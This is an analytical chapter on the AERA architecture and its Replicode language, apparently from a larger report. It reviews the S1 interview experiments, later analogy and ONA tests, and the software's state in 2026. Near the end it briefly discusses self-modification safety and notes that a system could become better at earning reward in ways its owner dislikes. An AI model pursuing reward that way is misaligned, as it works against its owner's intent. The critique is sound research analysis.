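AERA cannot guarantee that it will meet a deadline. It cannot interrupt a job, so an urgent job has to wait until a thread is free. The wait should usually be short, because the jobs are small. But the operating system can also pause a thread in the middle of a job to run something else, and AERA does not control how long the pause lasts.

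Engineers who build conventional real-time controllers meet deadlines by fixing the work in advance. They list every task, how often it must run and the longest time it can take, then prove that the computer can always finish on time, a property called schedulability. For example, if each of a controller's three tasks needs at most 2 milliseconds in every 10, the total is at most 6 milliseconds, so one processor can handle them all.

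Nobody can write such a proof for AERA without giving up much of what makes it useful. The system creates and deletes models as it runs, so its designers don't know how many jobs a given input will start later. It may also respond differently to the same situation because it has learned something since. Nivel and colleagues expect it to achieve its goals reliably even though the steps vary, but they explicitly exclude missions that require strict determinism.

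This rules out putting AERA in direct charge of an airbag. AERA could still be used in some machines with time-critical parts, because it works through separate devices that can have their own specialized software. For example, a conventional controller could keep a robot's motors steady from one millisecond to the next while AERA decides where the arm should go. Engineers could then prove that the motors will respond to a command on time, but they still couldn't prove that AERA will send it on time.

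## What was built with Replicode and how it has been judged

The main test of Replicode so far is S1, an AERA agent that learned to take part in an interview by watching two people hold one. Nivel and colleagues reported two experiments with S1 in 2013, as part of the HUMANOBS project. They chose interviews because conversation combines several kinds of input and depends heavily on timing, not because they aimed to build a lifelike interviewer.

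### The interview experiments

Two people, an interviewer and an interviewee, saw each other on screen as avatars, with a virtual desk and some objects between them. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms so that the avatars copied their movements, and microphones picked up their speech. Once S1 had watched for long enough, it replaced one of them and the interview continued.

S1 received the coordinates of labelled body parts, words from a Microsoft speech recognizer (with times accurate to about a tenth of a second), and data on pitch and silences from another program, so it did not have to interpret video or raw sound. It still had to work out how the words, gestures and actions fitted together.

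S1's seed contained four basic commands: move the hand, grab, release and point. It also contained categories such as colour, type of object and role in the interview, along with hand-written models of what the commands do. Finally, it had a few top-level goals. One was to please the interviewer, which Nivel and colleagues defined as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question.

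In the first experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to move blocks, with instructions such as "take the cube" and "put it there". The interviewee did not speak. In the second, the interviewer asked about the materials of the objects on the desk and how to recycle them. S1 had no grammar or list of permitted sentences for this, but its seed had extra models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to talk, and the interviewee for talking.

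In both experiments, S1 watched until it could accurately predict all the main types of event.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Three cubes and two spheres | A can, two bottles, a box, a newspaper and a wooden cube |
| Vocabulary | About a dozen words | 100 words |
| Time observed | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
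| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

Nivel and colleagues say the second experiment took hours rather than minutes because its sentences allowed far more combinations than everything in the first.

S1's seed covered moving objects with its own hand, but by watching the interviewer it learned that it could also get an object moved by asking. It learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture. It took "it" to mean the object that mattered most to its current goals, so after "take the blue cube", "put it there" referred to the cube. AERA uses the same priorities to allocate computing power, which saves time.

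The best evidence of generalization comes from a variation with a time limit. S1 had seen the interviewer interrupt the interviewee near the end, when time was running out. When S1 became the interviewer, the human interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted. A program that had memorized when interruptions happen would probably have waited until the end. This is only one example, but AERA's combination of prediction and goals should produce this kind of behaviour.

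### Weighing the results

Nivel and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the experiments show "without doubt" that S1 mastered the methods of communication it observed. One reason is that making no errors in a short test is weak evidence of mastery. The videos of S1 in the first experiment were about as long as the period of observation, so each role probably had fewer than 20 turns. If turns are independent, a system that makes a mistake in one of every six turns, on average, has about a 5% chance of completing 17 without one.

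The second experiment is more convincing. The sessions lasted tens of minutes, and at the pace of the human interviews, half an hour would contain about 200 turns. At an error rate of 1.5% per turn, the chance of seeing no errors would be about 5%.

The team found no errors when it inspected the videos. It also used t-pattern analysis, which finds sequences of events that recur with similar timing more often than chance would explain. One such sequence is a question, a look at the table, a look back and an answer. In the second experiment, the analysis found a pattern of 49 events that occurred in the human interviews and in the interviews with S1 in either role. The pattern covered 77% of the interviews' combined time.

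The t-pattern results are decent evidence that S1 picked up the rhythm of the interviews but weak evidence that it grasped their meaning, because an interviewee could do well on t-patterns by giving well-timed answers to the wrong questions. The reporting of statistical significance is also careless. Nivel and colleagues describe the common patterns in the first experiment as significant at 0.0005, but the adjacent table lists several at only 0.05. They acknowledge that the human interviews had more complex patterns and that S1 took turns slightly more slowly than people usually do.

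The experiments had no baseline. A useful one would have been a program that stored the questions, answers and gestures it observed and replayed them with typical timing. Such a program might have done well in the second experiment, because S1's human partner was one of the people it had watched, talking about the same objects. The closest comparison is with Gandalf, an earlier conversational agent of Thórisson's. S1's pace was closer than Gandalf's to that of human conversation, but the two systems did different tasks.

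There was also no ablation, in which researchers remove part of a system to find out how much it contributes. It is therefore unclear whether S1 would have done worse without strong requirements or without AERA's scheduler.

The choice of participants also limits what the results can show. The two people in the first experiment were developers of the system who improvised but knew which behaviours they were supposed to demonstrate. Nivel and colleagues argue that S1's skills should carry over to other people because the participants were not trained actors and had no script. They report no test of S1 with a stranger, which could have checked this.

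How much of S1's ability came from its programmers is also hard to tell. A companion report, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), includes the hand-written starting code for an earlier prototype. The code fills about 20 pages, roughly half of which deal with speech. The final architecture was more general, so S1 may have needed less starting code, but even a "small" seed can contain a lot of knowledge about the task.

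The companion report also limits the project's hardware to eight computers with eight processor cores each, and treats response times of half a second to five seconds as acceptable. The account of the S1 experiments does not state how much of this hardware S1 used or how many models it learned, so readers cannot use the results to estimate what a harder task would require. Nivel and colleagues concede that the work was too recent to support a claim of scalability, which they consider essential to showing bounded self-improvement in general.

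Two other case studies from the project, on the video games Pong and Sokoban, do not fill the gap because they used different architectures. Nivel and colleagues warn readers not to confuse these with AERA, although AERA incorporated most of the results.

In 2013, the team described human dialogue as a task that existing systems could not handle autonomously. Conversation with a computer is much less remarkable now that language models can discuss recycling, and almost any other topic, with anyone. S1 is still unusual for how little it had to observe. Twenty hours of talk is a tiny amount compared with the text that language models learn from, though S1 also had its seed and only had to handle 100 words.

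### Did S1 prove the language?

In 2013, Nivel and Thórisson wrote that Replicode was "proven to solve all the requirements" they had set for it. S1, a system built with Replicode, supports part of this claim. It held a conversation in real time, using models it had learned by observation, and it predicted events while pursuing goals.

The evidence for other requirements was much weaker. S1 did not use self-modelling to manage its own load, so the experiments did not test that ability. They also separated learning from acting, because S1 watched first and took part afterwards. It may have kept learning during the interviews, but the results do not show that it did.

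Showing that AERA works is also different from showing that it needs Replicode. Nobody compared S1 with a version of the same architecture written in another language. The extractors are C++ code inside the executive, so S1 did not have to invent its own method of programming. Replicode's simplicity may have made the extractors easier to write, but that helps the human programmers as much as the machine.

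The 2013 claim is hard to reconcile with the project's web page, where Replicode is described as neither fully implemented nor fully explored, and as coming without support or manuals. A charitable reading is that the design has a feature for every requirement but some features are unfinished, in which case "proven" was the wrong word.

### Later tests

Nivel and colleagues suggested an experimental comparison with NARS, Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which is also meant to work with too little knowledge and computing power. They thought NARS had a richer set of inferences, including analogy, but its treatment of time made it hard to use for real-time control.

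In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) tested ONA, a version of NARS, against four reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn from rewards. Each program had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Once it had learned the task, the researchers reversed the controls, so that the command for left moved the cart right, and later they changed them back.

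Only ONA performed about as well after the second change as it had at the start, but two of the reinforcement learners reached the required standard faster after each change. The researchers also divided ONA's observations into ranges by hand and gave it an extra command to do nothing.

AERA did not take part. Eberding and colleagues argued that its protection of strong models should help it handle such changes well. This is a reasonable prediction from the design, but they left testing it to the next phase of their research.

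Thórisson's doctoral student Arash Sheikhlar tested AERA on different tasks. In *Autonomous Causal Generalization*, Sheikhlar (2024) added a form of analogy to OpenAERA, the current version of the software, and tried it on a simulated robot arm. Without this addition, a model learned from cubes would not apply to a sphere if the model's requirement specified the shape.

In the first test, Sheikhlar taught the arm to pick up a small cube with a narrow grip and a large cube with a wide one. The arm then had to pick up two spheres and a cylinder. The large sphere matched three of the four parts of the learned condition, but not the shape. The system removed the shape from the condition and gave the new requirement a starting success rate of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. It chose the correct grip for all three objects.

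The second test included a misleading analogy. The arm had learned to turn its hand before grasping a rectangular block, and to grasp a sphere directly. A new rectangular block resembled the sphere in size and colour, so grasping it directly matched seven of eight conditions and got a starting rate of 0.875. Turning the hand first matched six and got 0.75. The arm tried the direct grasp and failed. The system then wrote a strong requirement against grasping rectangular blocks with the hand out of line, and the arm succeeded by turning its hand first. It did the same from the start with another block.

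In these tests the mechanism worked as Sheikhlar designed it to, which is useful evidence that the system can correct a bad generalization. But the tests involved only six new objects, and the simulator supplied labels such as "large" and "sphere", so the system already had the concepts it needed for the solution. Two successful demonstrations can't prove much about how often the method would work on tasks Sheikhlar had not chosen, although Sheikhlar writes that the experiments "practically prove" the hypotheses about analogy.

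The thesis also compares AERA with ONA, mainly by analysing how each would reason. ONA received typed statements about a cube and a sphere and did not control the simulated arm, so there are no scores to compare. Sheikhlar argues that AERA explores more efficiently, because it drops a plan after one failure while ONA does so only after several.

That helps in a simulator where the same action reliably has the same result, but it could cause problems with a real robot, whose grip might slip by accident. AERA could then write a strong requirement that wrongly links the failure to the object's shape, and stop trying an action that usually works.

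Another experiment in the thesis used four simulated mobile robots to show that a causal model can transfer to a new task better than one based on correlations. Sheikhlar ran it separately from OpenAERA, so it isn't evidence about Replicode.

### The software in 2026

Work on AERA continues at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, and Cisco has funded it since 2019. The code is public. According to OpenAERA's notes for new users, as of May 2026, only one folder of example programs really works, because the language's syntax has changed.

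In the table of functions mentioned earlier, 18 of the 20 functions that deal with facts and successes have at least one tick, compared with only 8 of the 17 that deal with failures and facts that do not hold. The functions without ticks include resolving conflicts between predictions and most of the reasoning about how to prevent an outcome. This gap is serious when a drive is a constraint, such as staying away from people.

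Learning from an unexpectedly achieved goal fact also has no tick, so an outside group wanting to repeat the S1 experiments might have to finish part of the software first.

The OpenAERA project also lists some unintuitive features of Replicode. For example, multiplying a number by a duration gives a plain number, but multiplying a duration by a number gives a duration. The project includes debugging large systems that work to within a few milliseconds among the main challenges, and says that many of the engineering problems are "only partially solved".

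On its home page, OpenAERA makes the much bolder claims that AERA-based agents "excel at handling novelty", unlike contemporary AI systems, and that AERA is the only implemented system for achieving bounded recursive self-improvement. The first claim goes well beyond what was demonstrated with a few blocks and one interviewee. The second depends on a narrow definition of self-improvement that excludes Claude's part in building its successors.

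### Judgments from outside the team

There are few independent assessments of AERA and even fewer of Replicode. Many of the people best placed to criticize the work took part in it. Antonio Chella, who objected to Thórisson and Helgasson's definition of autonomy, co-wrote both 2013 reports on AERA. Jürgen Schmidhuber also co-wrote both reports. He had proposed the Gödel machine, the best-known design for the proof-based self-rewriting that Nivel and Thórisson rejected.

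The comparisons with other architectures in the 2013 report are therefore the team's own. Nivel and colleagues criticize Soar, a long-established cognitive architecture, because it can consider only one sub-state at a time and cannot reason about the times attached to its knowledge. They fault the LIDA architecture for not explaining how it allocates computing power. These criticisms may be fair for systems meant to control machinery in real time, but the team did not test Soar or LIDA on S1's task.

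They also argue that AERA needs no special protection against destructive changes to itself. AERA changes in very small steps, and each new model starts with a low rating, so the model has little influence until it has made some correct predictions. They admit that a deceptive or adversarial environment could make the changes useless. AI safety researchers outside the team have published little about this argument. An obvious objection is that the argument covers only changes that make the system less competent, not changes that make it better at earning reward in ways its owner would dislike.

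The clearest sign of outside interest is ONA, developed by Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse. According to Sheikhlar, AERA partly inspired ONA's design. But ONA uses its own language, Narsese, so this influence is not an endorsement of Replicode.

Sheikhlar's three examiners judged the work more directly in 2024, calling the results a substantial step towards truly autonomous systems but wishing that the examples had been "a bit more complex and diverse". Carlos Hernández Corbato had co-authored the 2013 reports, so the opinions of the other two, José Hernández-Orallo and Marjan Sirjani, are more independent. All three were deciding whether the thesis deserved a doctorate, and they did not assess Replicode as a programming language in their report.
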